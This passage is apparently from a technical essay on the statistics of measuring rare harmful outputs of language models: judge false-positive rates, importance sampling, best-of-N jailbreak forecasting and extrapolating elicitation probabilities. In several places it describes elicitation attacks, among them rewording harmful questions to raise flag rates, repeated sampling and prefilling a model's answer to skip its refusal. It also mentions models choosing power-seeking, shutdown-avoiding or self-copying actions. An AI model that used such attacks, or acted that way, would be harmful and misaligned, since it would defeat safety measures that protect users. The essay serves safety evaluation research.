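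Estimating each detector's errors from agreement takes more. Two detectors give three independent numbers: how often each one flags an output and how often both do. There are five unknowns, namely p and an s and f for each detector. Three detectors give seven numbers and seven unknowns, so a solution becomes possible if their errors are independent. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (2014) does this with covariances. For two detectors, the covariance is the share of outputs that both flag minus the product of their separate flag rates. With independent errors, it equals

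C₁₂ = p(1 − p)(s₁ − f₁)(s₂ − f₂)

Any agreement beyond chance therefore comes from the behavior. The three pairwise covariances show how well each detector separates the two kinds of output compared with the other detectors, and a three-way covariance adds the information needed to estimate p. Researchers must also assume the detectors do better than chance, because reversing every label would fit the data equally well.

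*Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) suggests that classifiers' errors may be nearly independent when the classifiers use different design principles or sources of information. Two language models trained on similar text and given the same definition are unlikely to have independent errors. If researchers allow for dependence, they have more unknowns than equations. *Agreement Rate Initialized Maximum Likelihood Estimator for Ensemble Classifier Aggregation* (2018) notes that 13 classifiers would then have 8,191 separate and joint error rates to estimate, and assumes independence to avoid estimating them all.

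For rare behavior, the assumption has to hold almost exactly. With the keyword rule and judge from the example, true cases add only about 0.0005 to the covariance. If the model never self-corrected, but shared mistakes raised the rate at which both detectors wrongly flag the same output from 0.0010 to 0.0015, the covariance would be the same and the method would still report self-correction.

With a fourth detector, researchers can test whether the detectors' errors are correlated by solving the equations for each group of three and comparing the results. In *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020), the solutions were consistent when error correlations were small and conflicted when the correlations were large. But if all four detectors mistake the same search loops for reflection, the solutions could agree perfectly, because the equations cannot distinguish reflection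 from something else that all the detectors count as reflection.

### When the definition is in dispute

The response that tried 496 and then 492 is a false positive only under one definition. Liu and colleagues say it contains no self-reflection. But Gandhi and colleagues gave their judge "This sequence results in 1, which is not equal to 22" as an example of verification in Countdown, and noting that 3 does not divide 496 is the same kind of check. The same label on this response could therefore be wrong in one study and right in the other.

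Other studies use different criteria. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) assigns each step exactly one behavior and labels the check that finds a failure separately from the change of approach that follows. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) detects reflection with keyword lists that include "but", "maybe" and, for some models, "however". The 496 response contains "however". *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the term "Aha!" moment only for a change of strategy that improves performance, with adjustable thresholds for how rare the change was before and how consistently the model had failed. The 496 response would not qualify because the model keeps the same strategy.

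Definitions also change when researchers borrow them. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) adopts the framework of Gandhi and colleagues but replaces backward chaining with enumeration (going through the possible cases). *Your thoughts tell who you are* (2025) uses the same framework but describes backtracking as returning to an earlier stage to correct a mistake or explore an alternative, so the model no longer needs to have found an error. The unit of counting varies too. Gandhi and colleagues count every occurrence of a behavior, while *Critique-GRPO* (2025) counts each behavior at most once per response. If one model checks its work once in each of ten responses, and another checks ten times in one response and never in the other nine, counting occurrences gives both an average of one per response, while counting responses gives 100% and 10%.

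Trusted labels can correct a detector's mistakes under a fixed definition, but they don't determine which definition to use. Two teams could each label a million responses, measure s and f almost exactly, and still report different rates because they defined the behavior differently. Researchers can separate labeling problems from differences in definition by having several people independently label the same outputs under one written definition, then repeating the exercise with another definition. Disagreements under the same definition point to labeling errors or unclear wording, while a change in the rate between definitions reflects a difference in what the researchers are measuring. The panel on OLMo-3 settled its labels by discussion, so its results do not show how much its members initially disagreed.

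Researchers can avoid part of the dispute by measuring something narrower. Kou and colleagues inserted an arithmetic error into otherwise correct reasoning, let the model continue, and recorded whether "wait" appeared within two sentences. OLMo-3's base model wrote the word after 47.1% of the passages with an error and 19.9% of those without one. After reinforcement learning, the figures were 73.7% and 25.4%. This test needs no judge, because the researchers planted the errors themselves and only have to match a word. It can show that training made the word a more sensitive signal of planted errors, but not how often either model corrects its own mistakes.

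## Harmful answers scored by a judge over thousands of samples

Researchers who study harmful answers also depend on a definition, and they often apply it to far more outputs than anyone could read. Angell and colleagues drew 10,000 samples per question from each of five models, for a total of nearly 16 million outputs. Their 313 questions come from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of requests that a model ought to refuse. The questions included no wording meant to get around a model's safety training.

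The judge, also from StrongREJECT, is a version of Gemma-2B fine-tuned to score how much an answer would help someone who wanted to cause harm. One example answer in Angell and colleagues' paper scored 0.75, just enough to count as harmful. It contains a warning that forging identity documents is illegal, followed by general information about how people do it.

| Model | Questions with a flagged greedy answer | Questions with at least one flag in 10,000 outputs | False-positive rate that would produce the same share |
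|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% | 1 in 1,900 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% | 1 in 7,400 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% | 1 in 9,800 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% | 1 in 32,000 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% | 1 in 51,000 |

The last column is a sensitivity calculation that was not part of the study. It assumes that no output was harmful and that f was the same for every question, then finds the f at which 1 − (1 − f)^10,000 equals the observed share. It shows how accurate the judge has to be before the results can be taken at face value, but it is not evidence that they are false. If f were a tenth of the rate in the table, false flags would account for only about four points of Llama-3.1-8B's 74.0% and fewer than two points of Olmo's 17.9%.

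### How far the data limit the judge's errors

A constant f cannot explain the results by itself. Angell and colleagues also report that, in a subset of 100 questions, 11% had at least one flag in 100 outputs from Llama-3.1-8B, 17% from Qwen and 5% from Phi-4. The constant rates in the table would have given 1.3%, 1.0% and 0.3%. Flag rates therefore differ widely between questions. This could be because some questions really draw harmful answers more often, or because f also differs between questions, since some subjects lead a model to write answers that look harmful but are not.

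Comparing the models also limits f. If f were the same for every question and model, it could be no higher than about 1 in 51,000, because a higher rate would have given Olmo more flags. At that rate, false flags would account for less than six points of Llama-3.1-8B's 74.0%, but for more than half of Phi-4's 27.1%. If f differed between questions but not between models, false flags could account for at most 17.9 points of any model's total. In either case, most of the Llama and Qwen results would still hold. However, both limits depend on the assumption that the judge is equally accurate on all five models, which nobody has tested.

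Angell and colleagues did not compare the judge's labels with human ones. They list as a limitation that judges can make mistakes, and add that a capable misaligned system might produce harm that the judge misses.

### Measured error rates of judges

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), which introduced the judge, found that the fine-tuned judge's scores were 0.023 lower than human scores on average and typically differed from them by 0.084. The figure most relevant to f is the judge's average score on answers that people rated completely harmless, which was 0.035. That average would result if 4.7% of these answers scored 0.75 and the rest scored zero, or if 14% scored 0.25 and the rest scored zero. At a threshold of 0.75, f could be anything from zero to 4.7%, which is far too wide a range to settle a question about an error rate of one in 7,400.

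*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) tested several judges on two sets of human-labeled answers. StrongREJECT agreed with the labels on 89.5% of one set and 93.0% of the other. On the first set, another judge had the lowest false-positive rate, 5.8%, so StrongREJECT's was at least that high.

Such a rate cannot apply to the outputs in the study by Angell and colleagues. With f = 5.8%, 100 harmless outputs would contain at least one false flag 99.7% of the time, yet four-fifths of the questions put to Olmo had no flag in 10,000 outputs. This is probably because safety-trained models mostly give such questions a plain refusal, which is easy to label. Test sets contain many more hard-to-label answers, and one of these two left out refusals altogether.

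Hard cases matter even when they are rare. Suppose that one output in 430 from Llama-3.1-8B is a near miss, an answer that discusses the subject without giving real help, and that the judge flags 5.8% of near misses and no refusals. The overall f is then 0.058/430, or about 1 in 7,400. To estimate f, researchers need to know how often each model produces near misses and how often the judge flags them.

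Other harm judges have made more errors. In an audit for *SARSteer* (2025), a study of safety in models that take audio input, the judge flagged 43 of 314 safe answers (13.7%) and missed 3 of 186 unsafe ones. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports a false-positive rate of 3.7%, calculated as a share of all 270 audited answers. Its other figures imply that the judge flagged ten of about 75 harmless answers, so f was about 13%.

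The two audits disagree about the direction of the error. *SARSteer* treats its rates of unsafe answers as upper bounds because the judge made many more false flags than misses. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* treats its rates as lower bounds because its judge made 26 misses and ten false flags. But the direction depends on how common harmful answers are. The measured rate is too high whenever the share of false flags, f·(1 − p), is larger than the share of misses, (1 − s)·p. In the second audit, f and the miss rate were both about 13%, so the judge underestimates the rate only if more than half of the answers are harmful. In the audited sample, about 72% were. If one answer in 10,000 were harmful, the same judge would overestimate the rate more than a thousandfold.

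Checking a judge on a balanced sample has a similar weakness. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) ran 5,694 prompts from the safety benchmark AIRBench through Gemma 3n E4B, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. With five outputs per prompt, the judge flagged 0.63% of outputs, and 84 prompts had at least one flag. In a separate run with 150 outputs per prompt, it again flagged 0.63% of outputs, but the number of prompts with at least one flag rose to 290. One of the researchers labeled 200 outputs from this model and another without seeing the judge's labels. Against the researcher's labels, the judge had a precision of 81.1% and a sensitivity of 76.0%, which implies that it flagged 17 of the 104 outputs the researcher had labeled acceptable, or 16%.

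The judge flagged only 0.63% of all Gemma outputs, so its f there was at most about 0.63%, far below the 16% in the validation sample. The precision measured on the validation sample does not apply to Gemma's outputs either, because nearly half of that sample were real failures. Nobody knows what share of the flags on Gemma's outputs were correct.

The flags mostly fell on the same prompts in both runs. Of the 84 prompts with a flag in the short run, 76 also had one in the long run. If the flags had been spread evenly, about 61% of all prompts would have had one in the long run, but only 5% did. Either the model gives harmful answers to those prompts or the judge keeps misreading its answers. Repeating the run cannot show which, and Broadwater and Broadwater accept that judge errors can affect both runs.

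They also applied two criteria to answers by Qwen 2.5 7B to the 313 StrongREJECT questions. With a safety instruction in place, the two criteria gave the same label to 98.8% of the answers, but nearly all of these were answers that neither criterion flagged, and Cohen's kappa was only 0.387. If each criterion flagged the same share of answers, that share was about 1%, and only about two-fifths of the answers flagged under one criterion were also flagged under the other.

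Human labels contain errors as well. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reviewers who saw neither earlier label rechecked 84 answers on which an automatic judge and a human labeler had disagreed. Two of the judge's ten apparent false positives turned out to be harmful, and 16 of its 74 apparent misses harmless. The review did not cover answers on which the judge and the labeler had agreed, so any mistakes they shared remained. Measuring an f of one in 10,000 would require labelers who mislabel fewer than one in 10,000 harmless answers.

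### Importance sampling

Drawing 10,000 outputs for every question is expensive, and the main contribution of Angell and colleagues is a cheaper method, importance sampling. It draws outputs from a distribution in which flagged outputs are common, then corrects for the change. Angell and colleagues made an altered version of each model that produces flagged answers much more often. For each output x, they calculated T(x), the probability that the original model would write it, and Q(x), the probability that the altered model would. A flagged output then counts as T(x)/Q(x) instead of 1:

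estimate = (1/k) × sum of h(x)·T(x)/Q(x)

Here h(x) is 1 if the judge flags the output and 0 if not, and the sum runs over k outputs from the altered model.

Suppose the judge flags one in 10,000 of the original model's outputs and 20% of the altered model's. If all flagged outputs have the same weight, that weight is 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005. A run of 500 outputs from the altered model contains about 100 flags, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0005/500 = 0.0001, which matches the original model's flag rate. A run of 500 outputs from the original model would contain no flags about 95% of the time.

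On the StrongREJECT questions, 1,000 weighted outputs gave estimates that generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary ones. Across all their tests, which also covered flattery and made-up facts, Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute-force sampling.

Importance sampling lowers the variance of the estimate but doesn't correct the judge's errors, so the false-positive floor stays the same. In the average over the altered model's outputs, each possible output x contributes Q(x)·h(x)·T(x)/Q(x). The two Q(x) cancel, leaving T(x)·h(x), and the sum over all possible outputs is m, the share of the original model's outputs that the judge flags. This share includes false flags at their full frequency. Brute-force sampling converges to the same m, so the agreement between the two methods shows only that importance sampling estimates the flag rate well. Angell and colleagues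 also chose the altered model's settings partly to make flagged outputs likely, whether or not the flags were correct.

Some of the estimates are extremely small, such as a 5 in a trillion probability that Phi-4 answers one question harmfully. That estimate measures harm only if the judge's f is even lower, and confirming such a low f would take about 600 billion harmless outputs without a false flag. The comparison with brute force did not test estimates in this range, because it left out every question on which brute force had found no flags.

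An estimate can fall below the judge's own error rate. Suppose the judge wrongly flags one refusal in 100,000. The original model almost always refuses and the altered model refuses half the time, so each refusal has a weight of about 2. A run of 1,000 outputs contains about 500 refusals, so 99.5% of runs will have no false flags, and their estimates will not reflect the judge's errors. In the other 0.5%, a single false flag adds 2/1,000, or 0.002, to the estimate. The average over many runs is correct, but nearly every run gives too low a figure. An estimate of 5 in a trillion is therefore not evidence that the judge's error rate is that low.

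Importance sampling makes flagged outputs easier to audit because it produces many of them. If people read the flagged outputs and kept only the harmful ones, the weighted sum over those would estimate s·p, without the false positives. Angell and colleagues do not report such a check.

The method was used to study how rewording a question affects its flag rate. Another model wrote 25 versions of each of 309 questions, largely preserving the meaning, and some versions had flag rates thousands of times higher than the original. For Llama-3.1-8B on the subset of 100 questions, replacing each question with its most harmful version raised the share with a flag in 100 outputs from 11% to 61%. Picking the highest of 25 estimates favors both versions that draw harmful answers and versions whose harmless answers the judge mislabels as harmful. Further outputs from the chosen versions confirmed that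 the flag rates were high, but the same judge labeled those outputs.

### Projecting from a hundred attempts to a thousand

Another way to save samples is to extrapolate. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) use the results of a few attempts per question to predict how many questions will have at least one flag after many attempts. They assume that each question has its own flag rate, and that these rates follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Given a question's rate, the number of flags in n attempts follows a binomial distribution. They fit this Beta-Binomial model by finding the α and β that make the observed counts most likely.

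The projection depends mainly on α, which plays the same part as the exponent β in the power law of Schaeffer and colleagues. For large budgets,

uncovered share at N ≈ uncovered share at n × (n/N)^α

Suppose that 20% of questions have no flag after 100 attempts and that α is 0.5. Making ten times as many attempts multiplies the uncovered share by 0.1^0.5, or about 0.32, so the model predicts that 6.3% will have no flag after 1,000 attempts. Coverage rises slowly when α is small, although one passage in the paper has this reversed.

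Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 harmful requests from the benchmark HarmBench, using 12 combinations of attack method, model and judge. Predictions for 1,000 attempts, based on 100, were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. Predictions made by putting each request's observed rate into the coverage formula were off by 12.04 points, because a request with no flags in 100 attempts is then predicted never to get one. The Beta distribution passed a test of fit in nine of the 12 combinations.

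The "ground truth" in this comparison is the same judge's verdicts on a larger sample, so the small error shows that the method predicts the judge's flags, not whether those flags match harm. The choice of judge made a larger difference here than the forecasting error. For one attack on Llama-3.1-8B, a classifier built for HarmBench flagged 97.55% of requests within 1,000 attempts (predicted: 96.40%), while a judge based on GPT-4.1-mini flagged 87.99% (predicted: 88.88%). The HarmBench classifier gave the higher figure for all six pairs of attack and model, by an average of 4.1 points.

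False flags do the most damage on questions whose true rate is zero. Take 100 questions with 100 attempts each. Five of them draw a harmful answer half the time, and the other 95 never do. In one case the judge makes no mistakes, and in the other it wrongly flags one output on each of five harmless questions, or one in 1,900 of the outputs from the 95. The table shows the resulting fits, with β held at 1 to keep the calculation short:

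| | No false flags | Five false flags | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions flagged after 100 attempts | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| Fitted α | 0.010 | 0.020 | – |
| Projected for 1,000 attempts | 7.2% | 14.1% | 5% |
| Projected for 1,000,000 attempts | 13.4% | 25.3% | 5% |

Five mistakes in about 10,000 labels double the fitted α and roughly double every projection. The model treats a question with one flag in 100 attempts as having a low but real rate, which implies that some unflagged questions also have low rates and will produce flags later.

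The projections are too high even without false flags, because a Beta distribution gives no question a rate of exactly zero. Feng and colleagues describe an extension that lets a fixed share of questions have a rate of zero, so that coverage levels off below 100%. With clean labels, this extension would find the correct limit of 5% in this example. But it assumes that a question with a zero rate can never be flagged. False flags therefore permanently remove questions from that group and raise the estimated limit to at least 10%.

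If the judge kept flagging one harmless output in 1,900, it would flag about 44% of the questions after 1,000 attempts. The fit therefore overestimates the harm and underestimates the flags. Feng and colleagues mention, without identifying a cause, that their own predictions were more often too low than too high. A steady rate of false flags would have this effect, but so would other departures from the Beta distribution.

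### The verdict and the intended criterion

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, distinguish a judge's verdict from the criterion it is meant to apply. Researchers want to know whether an answer meets the criterion, such as breaking a company's policy, but they only observe the verdict. Even a precise criterion can fail to measure anything of interest. In their deliberately absurd example, an answer counts as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus", a rule that a judge could apply without error.

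A more realistic gap appears when the questions are not harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 questions, each meant to draw an answer that breaks a provider's rules. They found that, of the ten questions on political activities, one clearly asked for something that breaks OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline, and two were acceptable. If a judge flags every answer that complies with the request, its false-positive rate on an acceptable question, measured against the policy, is close to 1. Such a question counts as covered after one or two samples, and more sampling will not correct the error.

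The StrongREJECT judge may also flag answers that are detailed but useless. Its instructions reserve the top score for information that is specific, detailed and correct. A model with two billion parameters can recognize detail, but it probably can't determine whether specialized instructions would work. Such flags are false positives if the researcher is measuring how much help the tested model could give, but not if the researcher is measuring its willingness to help.

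Scoring the best of several outputs makes all these problems worse. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a comparison in which one attack method succeeded on 89% of requests and another on 31%. The first rate was based on 392 outputs per request and the second on one, so the two rates do not measure the same thing.

To test the effect of repetition alone, they sampled 50 outputs for each of the 160 questions from Llama 2 7B Chat at a very high temperature, without any attack. The judge flagged at least one output for 83% of the questions. Other researchers, who used a different judge, had reported 31% for one output per question and 88% for the best of 17 attack methods with about 50 attempts.

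Chouldechova and colleagues treat the judge as perfect in this part of their argument. But an f of about 3.5% would produce the 83% even if no output were harmful. Several of the audits above found higher error rates, so ordinary judge error could account for much of this result, unlike the result in the study by Angell and colleagues. Outputs at very high temperatures also tend to be garbled, and few validation sets contain garbled text. In an earlier study, a judge flagged outputs that consisted only of end-of-text markers, until the researchers filtered them out.

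In the comparison with 392 outputs, a scoring model picked the most promising output for each request, and the judge labeled only that one. This gave the judge only one chance per request to make a mistake, but the protection was limited because the researchers had trained both models in the same way, on different samples of similar data. When one model overrates an output, the other often will too, and choosing the highest of 392 scores tends to select overrated outputs. When Chouldechova and colleagues used the judge for both steps instead, the success rate was only modestly higher.

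### Judges that err more on some models than on others

A judge can make two equally safe models look different, even if it is equally accurate on both. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each give a harmful answer half the time, and the judge labels 80% of each system's answers correctly, but it reports success rates of 60% for one and 46% for the other. This happens if the judge flags 90% of harmful answers and 30% of harmless ones on the first system (s = 0.90, f = 0.30), and 76% and 16% on the second (s = 0.76, f = 0.16). If only one in 10,000 answers were harmful, the judge would report about 30% and 16%, and almost all of the difference would come from f.

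Two studies show signs of this in practice. In one, cited by Chouldechova and colleagues, Claude 2.1 had a distinctive way of answering safely that two judges often labeled as harmful, a mistake they rarely made on other models. In the other, success rates fell as models wrote longer outputs, possibly because the judge's error rates vary with length. Feng and colleagues cut off Llama's answers at 300 tokens and GPT-4.1-mini's at 500, so a judge whose error rates vary with length could also affect their comparison of the two models.

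In Angell and colleagues' results, a very small difference in f could change the order of two models. The judge flagged Llama-3.1-8B on fewer questions than Qwen2.5-7B at small budgets, but Llama overtook Qwen after about 1,000 samples per question and finished at 74.0% against 63.9%. Suppose the two models were in fact equal at 63.9% and the judge made no false flags on Qwen's outputs. An f of one in 30,000 on Llama's outputs would be enough to produce the ten-point gap. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's accuracy separately for each model. To rule out an f that high with 95% confidence, researchers would need about 90,000 trusted negatives from Llama alone, with no false flags among them.

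## Forecasts fitted to the most extreme cases

Feng and colleagues keep the questions fixed in their projections and increase the number of attempts at each one. After release, a model also receives new questions, and a few of them may be far more likely to draw a harmful answer than anything in the test set. Jones and colleagues try to forecast the highest elicitation probability p among the new questions. They test 100 to 1,000 questions, which they call queries, and make forecasts for up to 90,000.

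### Extending the top of the ranking

The method ranks the test queries by p and uses only those at the top. In a set of 1,000 queries, the highest p estimates the level that one query in 1,000 exceeds, and the tenth highest estimates the level that one in 100 exceeds. A forecast for 100,000 queries needs the level that one in 100,000 exceeds, and a set of 1,000 will almost never contain a query above that level.

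To extrapolate to that level, Jones and colleagues convert each p to an elicitation score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p and has no upper or lower limit. They take the ten highest scores and, for each one, the share S of test queries that score at least as high. They then fit a straight line by least squares:

log S = a·ψ + b

Solving S = 1/n for ψ gives the score to expect from the top query among n, and converting that score back gives the query's p.

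The line implies that −log p for the top query shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose p is 10^−12 at the top 1% of queries and 10^−9 at the top 0.1%. Then −log₁₀ p shrinks from 12 to 9, a factor of 0.75. The forecast for p is 10^−6.75 for the top query in 10,000 and about 10^−5.1 for the top query in 100,000, which is almost 9,000 times its value at the top 0.1%.

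Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives the reason to expect a straight line. For a wide range of distributions, the largest of many independent values approximately follows one of three families of curves. If it follows the Gumbel family, log S is close to a straight line at the top. Jones and colleagues argue by analogy that elicitation scores belong to this family, but do not prove it. They compare picking the best of n queries to training a language model for longer, which steadily lowers the logarithm of the error.

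*Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, by Pernice and Aranguri, suggests that the pattern may reflect how prompts vary within the dataset more than how the model's outputs are distributed, because each point on the line is a different prompt. If so, a line fitted to queries from one source might not hold for queries from another. Jones and colleagues did not test this, because their test queries and new queries always came from the same source.

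A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The study measured the responses of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both. When 900 queries were used to forecast the highest p among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within one order of magnitude of the actual value. Across all combinations of set sizes, including test sets of only 100 queries, 72% of the forecasts were that close.

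They compared the method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table shows the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten:

| Quantity forecast | Line through the top ten | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest p among the new queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries with p above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
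| Chance of at least one harmful output, with one output per query | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The baseline does worse because the many ordinary queries determine its curve, and they contain little information about the extremes. It underestimated the highest p in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the line.

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, even though 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Some of this error is unavoidable, because the highest p in a random set of queries varies from set to set. Schwarzer and Niekum analyzed the method in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* and found a built-in tendency to overestimate risk, which fits the low share of underestimates. But they also found that the forecast can be too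 low if the test set contains no examples of a rare kind of query with a high failure rate.

### The probability of one exact sentence

Most of these results involve no detector. Researchers can calculate the probability of a chosen text without sampling it. They give the model the query followed by the text, then multiply the probabilities the model assigns to each token of the text. A sentence of ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.1, has a probability of 10^−10. Sampling would take about ten billion outputs to produce it once, but the calculation takes a single pass through the model.

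For each substance, Jones and colleagues wrote one sentence that reveals an important ingredient or step, and they defined the behavior as producing that sentence. Under this definition, f is zero and s is one, so there is no false-positive floor, and the forecasts can start from probabilities far below what a judge could measure.

However, the definition covers only one wording. Jones and colleagues point out that an output doesn't count if the model names the same two ingredients in the opposite order. The probability of the sentence is therefore a lower limit on the probability that the model gives the information in some form, and the size of the gap is unknown.

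The gap probably also differs between queries, which could change their ranking. A query that asks for a scene from a novel might elicit the information as dialogue in 1% of outputs, but the bare sentence in only one in a billion. Another query might elicit the sentence in one in a million outputs, and the information in other words hardly more often. The method would score the second query a thousand times higher, although the first is far more dangerous. The ten queries used to fit the line may therefore not be the ten most dangerous.

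Jones and colleagues also calculated the probability of a single keyword from the sentence, given the query and all the words before the keyword. They used these probabilities to forecast how many queries exceed thresholds between 0.1 and 0.9, which the probabilities of whole sentences rarely reach. This method assumes that an attacker can write the beginning of the model's answer, so it skips the point at which the model would normally refuse. A high keyword probability may therefore show that the model can produce the information, but not that it would do so given only the query.

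Exact probabilities are better suited to multiple-choice questions, where there is nothing to paraphrase. In another experiment, Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 100,000 different system prompts (standing instructions that set up an assistant for a particular job) and asked it to choose between two actions, one of which involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of choosing that action were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal baseline. But they caution that a model's choice on such a question may not match what it does in an open-ended task, so the defined behavior may not be the one that matters, even though the calculation contains no labeling error.

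### Single tokens and known answers

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, used the narrowest definition of all, a single token. Their models used greedy decoding, so all the randomness comes from the input. They estimated

Pr[M(x) = t]

where x is a random input, M(x) is the token the model outputs, and t is the target token. This is a share of inputs, not of the outputs from one query, so it is closer to Jones and colleagues' share of queries above a threshold than to p.

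The researchers used three small models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or unconnected English words. Because checking for a token is trivial, they could find the true frequencies by brute force, running about 4.3 billion inputs for each model and kind of input. They then picked target tokens with frequencies between 10^−9 and 10^−5. The reference values for the rarest tokens are uncertain, because a token with a frequency of 10^−9 turns up only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, which gives its count a random error of about 50%.

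Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, too few to expect even one occurrence of any target by plain sampling. The most accurate methods were two forms of importance sampling that search for inputs producing the target. The next most accurate method uses the model's internal state just before the output. It splits each input's state into two parts, pairs every first part with every second part to make about 4.3 billion artificial states, and counts how many of these would produce the target. A simple method that fits a normal curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score did barely better than giving the same estimate for every token.

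That ranking depends on how the errors are scored. Importance sampling often found no input that produced the target, so its estimate was zero. Wu and Hilton's measure of error is undefined at zero, and before scoring they adjusted every method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true frequencies. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would have the true frequencies in real use. They repeated the comparison with a measure that accepts zeros. The search methods again often gave zero for the rarest tokens, while the method that recombines internal states overestimated probabilities, especially for those tokens. That method treats the two parts of the state as independent, although they are dependent in a real model.

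Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If each step has a probability of one half given the step before, 30 steps reach a probability of about 10^−9. This method had less bias, but its errors varied more from token to token. It did better than the recombining method when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, except for a tie on one model. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the recombining method did better because it tends to overestimate. So even with a perfect detector and a known answer, the best estimator depends on which errors a user can tolerate.

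Wu and Hilton acknowledge that single-token behaviors are unrealistic, since a developer worried about one token could block it. They suggest that the same framework could cover more complex behavior defined by another model. For example, GPT-4 could check the model's code for bugs, and the event would be that GPT-4 ends its reply with "YES". This event is exactly defined, but its probability is the measured rate m. An estimate of 10^−9 for "YES" would be informative about bugs only if GPT-4 wrongly answered "YES" less often than that.

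The same problem affects the use that Wu and Hilton's organization, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), has in mind. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* describes a "catastrophe detector" that would decide whether a model's proposed action would cause large-scale harm. Wu and Hilton note that preventing false positives would require defining catastrophe so strictly that no model could meet the definition by accident.

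### A keyword match as the detector

Jones and colleagues also sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to test their forecasts on something closer to real misuse. They counted an answer as useful to an attacker if it contained the keyword for that substance. They used 10,000 queries and drew 100 outputs per query, or 500 if fewer than ten queries had produced the keyword in the first 100. They left out substances for which a small preliminary sample contained a query that produced the keyword at a rate of 0.5 or more, because a developer would not need a forecast for those.

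The test sets had 100 to 1,000 queries, and the forecasts covered up to 10,000 queries. Forecasts of the highest rate were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. Assuming the highest rate would stay the same as in the test set gave an error of 0.47 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 3. The forecasts correctly predicted 75% of the cases in which the highest rate rose from below 0.5 to above it.

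These errors are much smaller than the 1.7 for exact sentences, but the possible range of error is also much smaller. The lowest measurable rate above zero is 1 in 100 with 100 outputs and 1 in 500 with 500 outputs. A query with p = 0.001 produces no useful answer in 100 tries about 90% of the time, and otherwise its measured rate is at least ten times too high. A measured rate of zero has no finite elicitation score, so a line through ten points needs ten queries with at least one flag each. All the usable rates therefore lie between 0.002 and 1, a range of less than three orders of magnitude. The experiment supports forecasts about queries that work at least once in a few hundred tries, but it does not test the much lower rates in the exact calculations.

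The keyword rule counts safety warnings that mention bleach as successes. It also counts an answer as a failure if it gives an ingredient's chemical name instead of the keyword. Several of the 19 keywords are common words or fragments, such as "red", "flow", "reverse", "carbon" and "3-". If the rule matches strings of letters instead of whole words, it will also find "red" in "required" and "considered". Leaving out substances with high initial rates probably removed the worst cases, but a keyword that appears in a tenth of all refusals would have stayed in.

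Jones and colleagues removed queries that contained the keyword so that the model could not repeat it from the question. Their appendix does not compare the keyword labels with human labels, so f and s for this detector are unknown.

### What labeling errors do to the line

With an imperfect detector, the fit uses the measured rate, m = f + p·(s − f), instead of the true rate p. How much this matters depends on how far the rates for the top ten queries are above f.

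Suppose the detector never misses, f is the same for every query, and researchers draw enough outputs to measure every rate exactly. The true p is 0.1% at the top 1% of queries and 1% at the top 0.1%. A line through these two points predicts a p of 12.9% at the top 0.001%, and suppose that this prediction is correct. The table shows how false positives change it:

| False-positive rate | Measured rate at the top 1% | Measured rate at the top 0.1% | Forecast at the top 0.001% |
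|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 1.00% | 12.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.11% | 1.01% | 12.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.20% | 1.10% | 9.3% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.10% | 1.99% | 5.2% |

The forecast hardly changes when f is a tenth of the lower rate, but it falls to less than half the true value when f is as high as the upper rate. False positives raise every measured rate, but they raise the lower one by a larger proportion, so the measured rates climb less steeply and the line extends this flatter slope. A developer could not treat false positives as a safety margin here, because they make the future risk look smaller.

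When the number of outputs is limited, false flags can also create a trend where there is none. If the model never shows the behavior but f is 0.01, most of 1,000 queries with 100 outputs each will get zero, one or two false flags. By chance, about three queries will get five or more, and about 15 will get four. A typical top ten would therefore have three queries at 5% and seven at 4%. Fitting the line to these ten points gives a forecast of about 7.8% for the highest rate among 10,000 queries.

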